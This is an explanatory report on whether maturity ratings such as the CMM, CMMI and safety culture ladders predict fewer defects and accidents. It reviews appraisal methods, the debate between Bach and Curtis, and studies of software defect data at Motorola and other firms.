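# Do maturity ratings of safety practice predict fewer incidents? Evidence from software, industry and AI developers

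## What a maturity level is and how a rating can be tested

A maturity rating places an organisation on an ordered scale, usually of five steps, according to how well it manages quality or safety. The idea comes from manufacturing, and software buyers adopted it in the 1980s. Safety specialists later built similar scales for airlines, hospitals and the process industries. Outside bodies now similarly grade AI developers' safety practices with a letter or a percentage, and readers tend to take a better grade to mean less danger.

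They may be right, but this is an empirical claim, and the older industries have had decades to check whether organisations with higher ratings go on to have fewer defects, accidents or other incidents (events in real use that caused harm or could have). The answer depends a good deal on what goes into a rating, so it helps to start with how people assign one.

### Seventeen late projects

The best-known maturity scale grew out of the US Defense Department's problems with software. In 1982 an armed services task force examined the software in weapon systems, the earliest of many such inquiries listed in the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025). Druffel (2017), in *A Technical History of the SEI*, traces the founding of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, to the state of defence software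 in 1984. The Air Force wanted the institute's help in choosing contractors, and Watts Humphrey, who joined from IBM in 1986, took on much of this work.

In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 19*, Humphrey recalled hearing about an Air Force study of 17 major software procurements. All of them had run late, by about 75% on average as he remembered it, so a four-year contract would take seven years. He asked how the Air Force had picked the 17 and learned that they were all of its large systems. He replied that the Air Force did not have a selection problem, because it had no good contractors to choose from. He proposed to identify what people who do good software work have in common and turn that into questions a buyer could ask.

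This was a problem for an instrument meant to predict performance, because if every project fails, nobody can tell from the record which practices separate failure from success. Humphrey insisted that each question be backed by some evidence linking the practice to good work, but by his own account hardly anyone had such evidence, so he relied on what he had seen succeed at IBM. His judgement may well have been good, but the questions were written before anyone had compared contractors' records.

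*A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987) lists yes/no questions by maturity level. A project reached level 2 if the answer was yes to at least 80% of the level 2 questions and at least 90% of those marked with an asterisk. For level 3, the same thresholds applied to the level 2 and level 3 questions combined, and higher levels followed the same pattern. The assessors then averaged the levels of the projects they had examined. Humphrey and colleagues noted that they had set the thresholds arbitrarily, for consistency. They based the method on the principle that past experience is a good predictor of future performance, but conceded that the principle has exceptions.

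### The five levels

Too many users mistook the questionnaire for the model behind it, so the SEI wrote the model out in full. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) give the version most people mean by "CMM" in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*. They credit Walter Shewhart's quality-control work in the 1930s, and they trace the five stages to a grid in Philip Crosby's 1979 book *Quality is Free*. Humphrey's staff at IBM had adapted that grid to software.

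| Level | What marks the organisation | One practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Results depend on who happens to be on the team | The model asks for nothing here; in a crisis, teams typically drop the plan and go back to coding and testing |
| 2. Repeatable | Managers plan and track each project on the basis of earlier ones | Staff estimate the size of the software by a written procedure, using past data |
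| 3. Defined | The organisation has one documented process, which each project adapts | Colleagues review one another's work to remove defects early |
| 4. Managed | Managers set numerical goals for quality and measure progress towards them | Staff look for a specific cause when a measurement falls outside its usual range |
| 5. Optimizing | The organisation keeps changing its process to prevent defects | Teams trace defects to their causes, fix the process and tell other projects |

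The CMM is a staged model, so an organisation has to meet every requirement of one level before it can be rated at the next. Levels 2 to 5 contain 18 "key process areas", such as project planning or peer reviews, each with its own goals. Paulk and colleagues justify the order by arguing that a team without basic management discipline will sacrifice its engineering practices as soon as the schedule slips, so there is little point in certifying those practices first. A level 1 firm can still benefit from peer reviews, but it cannot skip level 2. They expected moving from level 1 to level 2 to take several years in some cases, and each later move to take about two years.

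The levels form an ordinal scale, so level 4 ranks above level 3, but the distance between them is undefined. The 1987 practice of averaging levels across projects implicitly treated the steps as equal. The top of the scale was largely conjecture at first. Paulk and colleagues called levels 4 and 5 "relatively unknown territory" for software and had defined them by analogy with other industries and from a handful of examples.

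They nonetheless clearly expected projects at a higher level to finish closer to their targets, with less variation around them. The targets themselves would also improve, with lower costs, shorter schedules and better quality. Only the improvement in quality bears directly on incidents, because a firm could meet every deadline and still ship software that hurts someone.

The successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), kept the five levels. The Software Engineering Institute published a staged version for systems and software engineering, *Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), Version 1.1*, in 2001. Anderson (2012), in *CMMI Principles and Values*, counts 22 process areas in version 1.3 for development work. Only the goals are compulsory, and an organization can replace the expected practices with equivalents. Assessors can also score each process area separately.

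### How an appraisal reaches a level

In an appraisal, a trained team formally examines an organization and assigns it a maturity level. Paulk and colleagues describe two kinds. A firm commissions an assessment to improve itself, and its success depends on staff speaking openly. A buyer runs a capability evaluation, which is more like an audit, to help decide who gets a contract. The steps are much the same in both. People at the site fill in a questionnaire, and the team tallies the answers to decide what to investigate further. The team then visits the site to interview staff and read documents. Finally, it produces a list of strengths and weaknesses and a profile of the process areas that the site satisfies.

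*CMM Appraisal Framework, Version 1.0* (Masters and Bothwell, 1995) sets minimum rules for appraisal methods. The appraisal team draws on four kinds of evidence: written instruments such as questionnaires, presentations, interviews and documents. It may accept an observation only if several independent sources support it, including people who do the work or documents the work produced, so written policies alone are not enough. The team members, who need at least 25 years of combined technical experience, must then reach consensus on whether the organisation meets each goal.

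The rest of the rating requires no judgement. A process area passes if all its goals are met. A level passes if every applicable process area at that level and below passes, and the organisation receives the highest level it has passed. A firm that meets every goal at level 3 but misses one in configuration management, the level 2 process area for tracking versions and changes, is therefore rated level 1. Anderson makes the same point about CMMI, noting that a firm that has improved a great deal can still share a level with one that has barely begun.

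Firms at the same level can differ widely. Masters and Bothwell made the maturity level an optional output because they thought the number gives "minimal visibility" into the state of a firm's process, and they required ratings of the goals and process areas instead. A level also applies only to the unit that the team examined, which might be a company, one site or a single project. Paulk and colleagues warn that two appraisals of what looks like the same organisation can disagree because the teams sampled different projects. Anyone comparing a company's level with its incident count therefore has to check that both cover the same unit.

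These rules base the rating on what the organisation does, not on how its products perform afterwards. A low defect count in the field therefore cannot by itself raise the level, which helps a later test of the rating.

### Safety culture ladders

Safety specialists built their scales around attitudes and habits more than documented processes. The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations into three types by how information moves through them. DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, a guide from a research programme on software delivery, summarises his scheme. Pathological organisations focus on power and punish people who bring bad news. Bureaucratic ones focus on rules and neglect those people. Generative ones focus most on performance and have high levels of cooperation.

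Patrick Hudson, who began working on safety after the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster killed 167 men, expanded the three types to five levels: pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative. *Methodology for the Determination of a Process Safety Culture Index* (Siuta, Kukfisz and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest short definitions. A pathological firm pursues its business goals and hopes the regulator will not catch it. A reactive firm takes safety seriously, but acts only after something has gone wrong. In a calculative firm, managers run safety through formal systems and collect a lot of data, but workers have little involvement. In a proactive firm, workers begin to take the initiative. In a generative firm, people throughout the organisation treat safety as an inherent part of the business.

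Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, a magazine account of Hudson's ideas, gives his example of how a calculative firm can treat safety procedures as a formality. The 110 people aboard the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon were filing more than 100 safety cards a day, he says, "not that it helped". The rig had a blowout in 2010, though a scale that counted paperwork might have rated it highly.

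Placing a firm on a ladder takes more interpretation than assigning it a CMM level, because no fixed set of goals separates one rung from the next. The Keil Centre in Edinburgh, which drafted a five-level model in 2001, runs two-hour workshops where staff from a site's main work groups sort cards and discuss ten elements. These include the balance between production and safety, how supervisors behave and how the site manages contractors. Siuta and colleagues calculate an index from a questionnaire, and tried it out at one energy company with three locations in Poland. Other assessors work more like auditors, reading documents, watching people at work and interviewing them.

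A survey of this kind records safety climate, which is employees' shared perception of how much safety matters where they work. According to a review cited by Siuta and colleagues, climate can be measured, but it is doubtful that anyone can assess a whole culture. This doubt concerns construct validity, which is whether a rating measures the quality it is named after. A rating with weak construct validity could still predict accidents.

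### What a test needs

Predictive validity is the degree to which a rating forecasts outcomes that are measured later, so the rating has to exist before anyone knows the outcome. Hudson believes that the frequency and severity of accidents reflect an organisation's culture, but his support for this is retrospective. He says, "When we look back, it always was the culture." Siuta and colleagues also look backwards from accidents, and find a weak safety culture behind almost all of those reported. An investigator who knows that a refinery exploded will easily find signs of poor culture there, and will seldom visit the refineries that had the same habits but did not explode.

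Somebody other than the rater should also record the outcome, and the outcome should not affect the rating. The possible inputs to Siuta and colleagues' index include injuries, lost working time, casualties and the cost of incidents. Including them may be sensible for a manager who wants a single picture of the firm, but it makes a test circular, because a site with few injuries gets a better score partly for having few injuries. A subtler version of this problem arises when an assessor already knows that someone died in a workshop last year, because that knowledge could influence the rating.

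Raw incident counts are also inadequate because they ignore exposure, the amount of activity, such as hours worked, in which an incident could have occurred. If one site has ten injuries in two million hours of work and another has four in 400,000 hours, the first has more injuries but half the rate, at five per million hours against ten. Studies of software usually divide defects by the size of the program. This measure, called defect density, adjusts for how much code there is but not for how heavily people use it. For an AI developer, the equivalent of hours worked might be the number of conversations its models have served.

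The hardest requirement is that the organisations be comparable in the other ways that affect incidents. A contractor writing a new kind of flight-control system faces more trouble than one updating a payroll program, whatever their maturity levels. Paulk and colleagues acknowledge that unprecedented systems lower what even a mature process can achieve. Size also matters. Hudson thinks the higher levels are probably easier for small organisations to reach, so a study that finds fewer accidents at those levels may partly be comparing small firms with large ones. Researchers can match firms by size and type of work, or adjust for differences statistically, but only if they have measured those differences.

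Testing a rating also requires variation in both ratings and outcomes. Humphrey's 17 contracts were all late, so they could not have validated any rating system. An industry in which every firm is at the same level could not validate one either.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"Maturity ratings work" can mean at least three things, and writers on both sides often slide between them.

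- Higher-rated firms have fewer incidents than lower-rated ones. To check this, a researcher compares different firms over the same period.
- A firm that climbs will have fewer incidents than it had before. This takes records from the same firm at several levels, with the same way of counting throughout.
- The rating causes the fall. Here the researcher also needs to know what would have happened without the climb, most plausibly from similar firms that stayed where they were.

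Anderson explains maturity with an example from car insurance that happens to show how these differ. Insurers know that 18-year-old men have more accidents than 55-year-old women, and they can set premiums on that basis without knowing why. But the young man may not be as safe as the woman when he turns 55, because part of the gap may be due to sex rather than age. And if he does have fewer accidents as he ages, it may simply be because he drives less or has a better car.

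The same difficulties apply to firms. A level 5 contractor may have steadier customers and more experienced engineers than a level 2 contractor, which would not gain either just by climbing three levels. If incidents fall as a firm climbs, new equipment or a change of management might explain both. Incidents can also affect practice. Hudson describes managers who see the accident figures improve, decide that the problem is solved and let the firm slip back to a lower level.

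The causal claim has two versions. The practices that a level requires might prevent incidents, or being rated might prevent them by getting people's attention. Paulk and colleagues gave some support to the second version when they counted staff commitment and enthusiasm among the most valuable results of an assessment. If attention accounts for most of the effect, a firm could benefit from an appraisal without gaining a level, and a firm that gained its level through paperwork alone might not benefit at all.

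How much evidence people need about a rating depends on how they use it. The SEI offered the same five levels to buyers choosing a contractor and to managers trying to improve their own firm. A buyer only needs the rating to predict how a contractor will perform, but a manager about to spend two years moving from level 2 to level 3 needs the move itself to improve results. So would a regulator who required AI developers to reach a minimum level.

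## Three views of what a high rating shows

People who build, use or criticise maturity ratings hold roughly three views of what a high rating shows. Some think a highly rated organisation will have fewer failures, because the practices behind the rating prevent them. Others think a rating mostly reflects an organisation's paperwork and its opinion of itself. A third group thinks a maturity model can help a firm examine its own work but is a poor way to rank firms. Some people hold more than one of these views. Bill Curtis, who co-wrote the CMM, has argued for both the first and the third.

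### High ratings forecast fewer failures

The case for using ratings as forecasts starts from a manufacturing idea that Humphrey (1987) applied to software in *Characterizing the Software Process*. A process is under statistical control if repeating the work in roughly the same way gives roughly the same result. Humphrey argued that once a firm reaches that point, it can get consistently better results only by improving the process. If he was right, someone who knows a firm's process can predict a good deal about its next product. Paulk and colleagues therefore expected "extremely reliable software" from firms at the top maturity levels.

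In TechTarget's interview *CMMI*, Curtis says the idea began when IBM's senior managers asked Humphrey what separated their great development centres from the troubled ones. Humphrey concluded that the great ones had a better process. Curtis gives no figures for this comparison, so the argument depends mostly on whether the mechanism is plausible.

The mechanism begins with colleagues reading each other's designs and code before anyone runs the program. Humphrey's rule of thumb was that finding and fixing a bug this way takes one to four working hours, compared with 15 to 20 in a typical function or system test. With 1,000 hours, a team would fix 50 to 67 bugs by testing alone and at least 250 by inspection, if there were that many to find. He admitted that little data had been published, and he took the numbers from a 1975 conference paper. He still wanted some testing as a check on human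 error.

Teams without basic planning tend to drop reviews when the schedule slips. Curtis argued in *A Mature View of the CMM* that rushed staff also make more mistakes, which nobody catches until they are expensive to fix. He estimates that most software projects spend 30% to 45% of their time reworking faults found late. So the planning practices at level 2, which seem to be about deadlines, could also affect defects.

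At level 3, the next step, a firm writes down the design, testing and inspection methods that worked best on its past projects and combines them into a shared process, so a new team doesn't have to rediscover them. Curtis compares this to golf, where an instructor can't correct a beginner's swing until the beginner can repeat it. To check that people follow the process, Humphrey proposed an assurance group, 5% to 10% of the size of the development staff, with its own reporting line to senior management.

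A firm without a shared process can repeat its successes only on familiar work. Humphrey warned that a level 2 group experienced with compilers, which translate code for a machine, would probably have serious problems if assigned a control program. A level 2 rating is therefore some evidence of how a firm will do on its next similar project, but much weaker evidence of how it will do on a novel one.

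Once projects work in the same way, managers can learn from their numbers. Suppose reviewers usually find about ten defects in every thousand lines of code, but find only two in a new component. The code may be unusually good, or the reviewers may have hurried, and a level 4 firm would check which before shipping. If every team reviewed code differently, the drop might only reflect how this team does its reviews.

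At level 5, staff also ask why a defect arose. They might find that several bugs arose because two teams read the same interface document differently. Changing how teams agree on interfaces could prevent other teams from making the same mistake, which fixing the individual bugs would not.

All of this concerns defects rather than incidents. One surviving bug in a braking system can matter more than a hundred in a settings menu, so the forecast also requires good practice to remove the dangerous defects along with the trivial ones. Humphrey pointed to missile aborts and enormous financial losses that software bugs had already caused, and he expected the risks to grow as systems became larger and harder to test.

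Patrick Hudson makes a similar argument about accidents, but his mechanism depends on what people are willing to tell each other. In Flight Safety Australia's account, workers in a good safety culture report their own errors and near misses, even though these are hard to admit and hard for managers to hear. Everyone agrees in advance on which behaviour is acceptable and what the consequences are for unacceptable behaviour. Managers listen to experts who are low in the hierarchy and make reforms even when they are expensive. Someone who can act on a problem therefore hears about it while it is still only a near miss.

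Ron Westrum's examples both come from NASA. He regards the rescue of Apollo 13 as a generative response and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia as bureaucracy at its worst. The examples make the idea vivid, but again he judged them already knowing how they turned out.

### Ratings record documents and self-image

James Bach attacked the CMM while he was a process specialist at the software company Borland. In *The Immaturity of CMM*, Bach (1994) argued that firms selling packaged software, such as Microsoft, Apple and Borland itself, would probably all be rated level 1, because they rarely managed their requirements documents as formally as level 2 demands. Yet these were some of the most successful and innovative companies in the industry. A government auditor had told him that IBM scored high, but IBM had made "a real mess" of a large automation project for the Federal Aviation Administration.

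Bach thought that ratings go wrong because they assess the wrong process. When a firm tries to make its process official, it often ends up with an oversimplified public version and a much richer private one that skilled staff have to practise in secret. An appraiser is likely to see more of the public version. Bach doubted that anyone could write down the private one. He wrote that nobody has produced a procedure that lets a person play chess reliably well, and that software problems are probably at least as complex.

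A level could also hide good practice. Borland's teams held project post-mortems to improve how they worked. This looks a lot like the defect prevention that the CMM places at level 5, but the teams would get no credit for it at level 1.

Bach was also unimpressed by the evidence. He wrote that the CMM drew on the experience of "very knowledgeable people", so a different model from other knowledgeable people would be equally justified. He thought the success stories might show only that people do better when they work together on anything. Ruling that out would require controlled comparisons of the CMM with other models, as well as records of firms that had tried the CMM and failed, which were scarce.

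Curtis replied that researchers had found few volunteers for the control group, since shareholders would object to their company receiving placebo improvements. That is a fair practical point, but the comparison is still missing. His reply to Bach's list of successful firms was stronger. He wrote that personal computer software companies were notorious for shipping defects, and that one large company made customers accept that they used its software at their own risk. Most of the firms in the computer magazines of 1983 and 1984 had since disappeared. Bach was looking at the survivors and measuring success by sales and innovation, which are poor measures of how often the software failed.

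Bach's criticism is also narrower than his tone suggests. He said he did not know whether the CMM suited its original purpose of evaluating contractors, and he objected mainly to its use as a general guide to good software work. By 1999 he considered it useful as a list of issues to think about.

The two men disagreed about IBM's aviation project too. Curtis said IBM officials had admitted bypassing many of their standard processes to meet the customer's unrealistic schedule. That may well be true, but it doesn't justify the rating. Humphrey's own best test for a level 1 organisation was whether it abandons its procedures in a crisis, so a high rating ought to predict that a firm will stick to them. If defenders can excuse every failure at a highly rated firm by saying that it abandoned its process, no failure could count against the rating.

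The safety researchers Rae and Provan (2019) make a more general version of this sceptical argument in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. They distinguish "safety work", the activities an organisation carries out mainly to manage safety, from "the safety of work", the prevention of injury. For example, filling in a risk assessment for a scaffold is safety work, while keeping the scaffold from collapsing is part of the safety of work. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance. It may prevent injuries, but evidence that a firm is doing it takes the place of evidence that the work is safe, which is extremely hard to get.

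In Rae and Provan's account, this can happen without anyone being dishonest. Some firms have inflated their ratings, but that is a separate problem. Safety work helps people make sense of an uncertain world. A firm that did none also could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and so could not pursue its main business. An organisation may therefore have good reasons to continue activities that have no effect on injuries.

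*Smoke Screen Safety*, a hostile blog post about the paper, lists the four kinds of safety work that Rae and Provan distinguish:

- Social: affirming that the organisation values safety
- Demonstrated: proving safety to outsiders
- Administrative: setting rules and following them
- Physical: changing the work environment

The blogger rejects the whole scheme, arguing that safety is about helping people to tackle risk. The list is still useful for thinking about what an assessor sees. An assessor can easily find posters, certificates and written procedures in an afternoon, but needs much longer to learn whether the guard on a machine suits the way people really use it.

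The same researchers also studied safety professionals at work, together with Sidney Dekker, a well-known critic of safety bureaucracy. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that these staff concentrate on administrative, demonstrated and social work, and that it is organisationally difficult for them to make physical changes. They often could not state an objective for their tasks, and line managers' goals took priority over their advice. An ethnography can show how people spend their time, but not whether firms with more of this activity have fewer injuries. Such firms might have fewer if the managers who pay for the paperwork also pay for machine guards.

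This criticism probably applies less to CMM appraisals than to a questionnaire that managers fill in about themselves, because the appraisal rules require supporting evidence from people who do the work or from what the work produced. It is harder to answer for regulators who rely on management systems. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a talk for the Australian regulator Comcare, Rae and Provan ask what evidence inspectors have that regulating such systems changes what happens on the front line.

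### Good for self-improvement, poor for ranking

Curtis defended most of the CMM's reasoning against Bach but still distrusted the levels. In the TechTarget interview, he says the model "is not a quality standard" and that a firm with a highly mature process can still have defects. He also says his team had data within three years showing that the CMM reduced defects. These claims are compatible because a set of practices can lower defects on average while the level remains a rough guide to any particular firm.

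By the time of the interview, Curtis worked for CAST, which sells software analysis tools, so he had a commercial reason to direct attention away from process. But he had made similar warnings in his earlier reply to Bach, and I give those more weight because he then worked for a firm that sold CMM services.

Curtis recalls that in the early 1990s executives at respected companies kept telling him "Level 5 by 1995!", then lowered the goal to level 2 or 3 as the date approached. A firm that aims for a level works on answering "yes" to particular questions. At the next assessment, everyone wants the higher rating, so staff give prepared answers and the assessors learn little about what is wrong. Aiming for a level can therefore ruin the assessment even for the firm's own use.

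Humphrey had seen a similar danger in the data firms collect about their own work. He wrote in 1987 that process data "must not be used to compare projects or individuals", because the data become less reliable once managers judge people by them. He compared this to the Fifth Amendment, which protects Americans from having to testify against themselves. Even honestly reported data could mislead, since the lines of code a programmer writes in a month can vary more than a hundredfold depending on what people count.

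In the same year, Humphrey helped write the questionnaire for assessing contractors. He could do both without contradiction because the questionnaire covered practices and did not rank firms by their defect figures. But a contractor bidding for work has much the same motive to distort its answers as a programmer whose boss sees the numbers.

The SEI eventually gave buyers a similar warning. Elm, Dutton and colleagues (2007), in *Understanding and Leveraging a Supplier's CMMI Efforts*, caution that high ratings alone "do not guarantee program success". A Defense Department official summarised their guidebook in a set of slides, Baldwin (2007), in *CMMI—Update and Next Steps*, with advice that includes the following:

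- Don't ask for maturity levels in a request for proposals. Ask for capability in the processes that matter most to the programme.
- Read the appraisal disclosure statement to find out which part of the company the appraisers examined.
- If a supplier claims level 4 or 5, find out which processes it actually improved.
- After awarding the contract, check that the project team is using the processes the supplier promised.

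Baldwin illustrates the second point with a company whose rating comes from a few projects in one division, though a different division will run the buyer's project. Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues (2007), in *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite*, add that separate scores for each process area tell a buyer more than a single level does. Suppose a buyer expects its requirements to change constantly. If it compared only levels, it would choose a level 3 bidder that is merely adequate at handling changes over one that is excellent at it but sits at level 1 because it missed a goal in an area that hardly affects this job.

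This advice is milder than Humphrey's rule about data because it still lets buyers compare suppliers, using more detailed information. Curtis says the SEI similarly trained its evaluators to weigh each bidder's strengths and weaknesses without scoring a level.

Official advice has not always taken this view. The CMMI Institute quotes a 1999 Defense Department memo that set level 3 or its equivalent as the minimum to aim for on the department's largest programmes. ISACA's *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2025) advises government buyers to verify a bidder's rating by asking for the appraisal number and expiry date, the disclosure statement, the findings and a performance report. ISACA publishes the model and so has an interest in demand for appraisals, but its advice gives buyers more information than the rating alone.

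### Where the views part

The views disagree most obviously about whether higher-rated organisations have fewer failures. A clear association among firms of similar size and type of work would count heavily against the view that ratings only record paperwork. It would trouble Curtis much less, since he expects the practices to help on average. A sceptical buyer would be persuaded only if the level also added something to what the buyer could learn from the supplier's past record.

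People also disagree about what the levels measure. A single number makes most sense if firms tend to adopt good practices together and in order. Bach thought nearly all of the practices could be useful at level 1. Curtis defended the order but applied it loosely. He normally recommended that a firm set up a process improvement group near the start, though the CMM lists this at level 3. If practices don't improve together, a separate rating for each one should predict failures better than a single level.

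A rating could predict incidents well when little depends on it, then stop predicting them once contracts depend on it. Results from firms that volunteered for an appraisal to improve may therefore not apply to firms that needed a certain level to bid. Anyone who trusts ratings as forecasts has to believe that appraisers can see through prepared answers, or that firms that prepare for the appraisal end up adopting the practices anyway.

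Finally, all of this assumes that researchers can count the outcomes. Rae and Provan think that the safety of work is extremely difficult to measure, and if they are right, accident counts are weak evidence for or against a rating. Hudson's argument adds to the problem, because a site where workers freely admit near misses will record more of them than a site where workers keep quiet.

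## Software: whether higher CMM and CMMI levels meant fewer defects

Software is a good place to test maturity ratings because testers and users log defects individually so that somebody can fix them. Some researchers have followed a single company as its rating rose, and most report large improvements. Others have compared projects from companies at different levels, and the main study of this kind found much smaller differences.

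### One system over 20 years

Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, followed a division of a large information technology company that spent 20 years building an inventory management system for one customer. The system grew to 7.7 million lines of code while the division rose from CMM level 1 to level 5. Appraisers from outside the site assigned the levels. If a project ran for six months at level 2 and six at level 3, the researchers scored it 2.5.

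The researchers had records of 7,545 defects. Testers found 6,190 before the customer accepted the software, and users found the other 1,355 in operation. The researchers called a defect severe if it crashed the system or stopped a function from working, for example by losing data. The rest were minor or cosmetic. The developer's contract required it to fix severe defects quickly, which gave it a reason to call them minor, but the customer also reviewed each classification. Severe defects made up 57.9% of those found in testing and 61.1% of those found in operation. These were failures in an inventory system, so most were very different from accidents that hurt people.

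The researchers wanted to know whether a defect was less likely to be severe when the division had built the software at a higher level. They used a probit model, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes. The model gives each defect a score based on the maturity level, the size and complexity of the project, and how ambiguous the customer's requirements were. It then turns the score into a probability using the normal, bell-shaped curve:

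P(severe) = Φ(b₀ + b₁ × level + b₂ × size + …)

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution below the score, so a score of 0 means a 50% chance and a score of 1 means an 84% chance. A negative b₁ means defects are less likely to be severe at higher levels, but it isn't a change in percentage points.

For defects found before release, b₁ was −0.069. The average severe share was 57.9%, which corresponds to a score of about 0.20. One more level lowers the score to 0.13, which corresponds to a severe share of 55.2%. The researchers report this drop of 2.7 percentage points as a marginal effect of −0.027.

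For defects found in operation, b₁ was −0.370 and the marginal effect was −0.140, so one more level would cut the severe share from 61.1% to about 47%. For a project of average complexity, the model predicts a severe share of 80% at level 1 and 26% at level 5. But half of the defects came from software built at roughly level 2 or below, so there is much less data for the higher levels.

The result for defects in operation is also much better supported than the pre-release result. Before any adjustments, the correlation between level and severity was −0.153 in operation and near zero (−0.009) before release. The pre-release coefficient has a p-value of 0.032, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if maturity made no difference. However, this comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give a p-value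 of about 0.064, above the conventional 0.05 cut-off.

The benefit depended a lot on the project's size and how clear its requirements were. From level 1 to level 5, the predicted share of severe defects before release falls from 69% to 44% on large projects but rises slightly on small ones, from 58% to 61%. It falls from 64% to 47% when requirements are clear, but only from 63% to 59% when they are ambiguous. This roughly fits Humphrey's argument, since a small team can coordinate without much formal process, and no process can make up for a customer who is confused about what they want.

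### A smaller share is not the same as fewer defects

The model estimates how likely each defect already found is to be severe, not how many defects the software has. Suppose a project has 60 severe defects and 40 minor ones. If a better process halves both, the severe share stays at 60%, even though users have half as many serious failures. If testers instead log misspelled labels more diligently and the minor count doubles to 80, the severe share falls to 43%, though the software is no better.

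Harter and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that the overall defect rate fell as well. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) examined 30 products from a major IT firm and found that higher maturity went with higher quality. *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), by the same team, also described a 30-product study, using data on 3.5 million lines of code written between 1984 and 1996. The team counted the defects that the developer found before customer testing and those that the customer found before accepting the product, so neither count includes defects found in real use. Quality improved with each round of process changes, but by less each time.

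Their equations relate the logarithm of quality to the logarithm of the maturity level, so they treat the step from level 1 to level 2 as a doubling of maturity and the step from level 4 to level 5 as a 25% rise. That may be a sensible approximation, but the CMM doesn't define the distance between levels.

*Process Maturity and Software Quality* (Harter and Slaughter, 2000) examined quality in operation as well as at earlier stages, using about 32 products that one company developed over 12 years. Maturity predicted quality in development, in the customer's acceptance tests and in operation. The evidence was weakest for operation, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.058 in the simpler model and 0.036 in the alternative. Products that did well at one stage also tended to do well at the next. Multiplying the coefficients from the simpler model suggests that about half of the link between maturity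 and quality in operation comes from quality the product already had at earlier stages.

These four papers are probably not four independent confirmations, because they may all study the same division. Harter and Slaughter worked on all of them, and three describe the systems integration division of an IT company. Only two of those three describe the product. One describes an inventory system and the other a material planning system.

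The division's maturity level also rose over time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. Over 20 years the division could have acquired better tools, and its staff and customer had time to get to know the system. Harter and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The programming language stayed the same, nobody reused code, and team experience, turnover and size had no significant effect. But their model doesn't control for the year. The best test would be year 13, when the division fell from level 3 to level 2 before recovering the next year. A temporary rise in severe defects then would be hard to explain by the passage of time. The researchers report that the share of defects that were severe moved in the opposite direction to the maturity level over the whole period, but they didn't analyse the dip separately.

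The large number of defects can also make the results look more precise than they are. All defects in a project share that project's maturity score, so 7,545 defects provide far fewer than 7,545 separate tests of maturity.

At Hewlett-Packard, by contrast, serious defects fell less than defects overall. Harter and colleagues report that the company aimed to cut its post-release defect density tenfold in five years, and its number of critical and serious defects by the same factor. After nine years it had cut defect density sixfold but serious defects only 2.5-fold. If both figures refer to the same amount of code, a product that once had 600 defects, 100 of them serious (17%), would now have 100 defects, 40 of them serious (40%).

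The two figures may not be comparable, because the goal for serious defects was a count rather than a density. If Hewlett-Packard was shipping more code by the end, the density of serious defects fell by more than 2.5-fold. The figures also reflect an improvement programme rather than a change in maturity level. Still, a company can apparently remove most of its defects and leave a large share of the serious ones, so defect density alone is a poor substitute for a count of serious failures.

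### Motorola and the early adopters

The best-known defect figures by level come from Motorola's Government Electronics Division. In *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola*, Diaz and Sligo (1997) compared about 34 of the division's projects. Because the projects used different programming languages, they converted all code to equivalent lines of assembly language, a low-level notation. Projects at level 2 had 890 defects per million lines, compared with 411 at level 3, 205 at level 4 and 126 at level 5, so the defect density roughly halved with each level.

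These were "in-process" defects, meaning problems found after the phase of work in which they were introduced. A design mistake that a programmer noticed during coding would count, even if no customer saw it. The projects also rated themselves each quarter, scoring their own activities from 1 to 10. To reach a level, a project needed an average of at least 7 in every process area required for that level. An independent team placed the division at level 4 in 1995, but that doesn't validate each project's level. Motorola was also running other quality and speed programmes, and Diaz and Sligo accept that maturity does not explain all of the improvement.

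Many of the projects were also unfinished. Diaz and Sligo tried to correct for this by counting only the share of each project's code that matched its percentage of completion. But a design mistake may not be found until testing, so an early project will probably have fewer known defects even after this correction. The division was trying to start all its new projects at level 5, which suggests that the level 5 group contained more early projects. If so, part of the sevenfold gap comes from comparing early projects with late ones. Diaz and Sligo planned to repeat the analysis once all the projects had finished.

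An earlier SEI study came closer to measuring what customers experience. In *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement*, Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues (1994) asked 20 early adopters of the CMM for data, and 13 took part. Five of the 13 supplied figures on defects reported after release, which fell by 10%, 11%, 39%, 70% and 94% a year.

The two organisations with the largest falls had been improving their processes for 18 months or less. One had shipped a major release near the start of the period and much less new code afterwards, and the other had started with a relatively high defect density. The fall of 39% a year is more impressive because the organisation sustained it for nine years. At that pace, about 1% of the original defect rate would remain. Customers had reported no defects in the new and changed code of its last release.

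Herbsleb and colleagues called the participants an "opportunistic sample", noted that all of them had had good experiences, and presented the results as a sign of what is possible in a favourable setting. They also related the falls to years of improvement work rather than to maturity levels, so their figures don't measure how much difference a level makes.

One of their case studies suggests that the practices may matter more than the level. The Phoenix site of the computer company Bull HN began inspecting designs and code in April 1990, five months before its first assessment put it at level 1. The CMM doesn't require peer reviews until level 3. Customer defect reports at the site fell by 7% to 10% a year. When it began to inspect bug fixes as well, the number of faulty fixes halved, even though only about 13% of the inspections found anything wrong. Herbsleb and colleagues suggest that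 staff may have taken more care because they knew a colleague would check their work. The case seems to support James Bach's earlier argument that nearly all of the CMM's practices could be useful at level 1.

### Comparing different companies

This evidence doesn't show whether a level 5 supplier will deliver software with fewer defects than a level 3 supplier. *The Impact of Process Maturity on Defect Density* (Shah, Morisio and Torchiano, 2012) came closer to answering that question by comparing 32 projects from companies with a CMMI appraisal and 29 from companies without one. The difference in defect density was small and not statistically significant.

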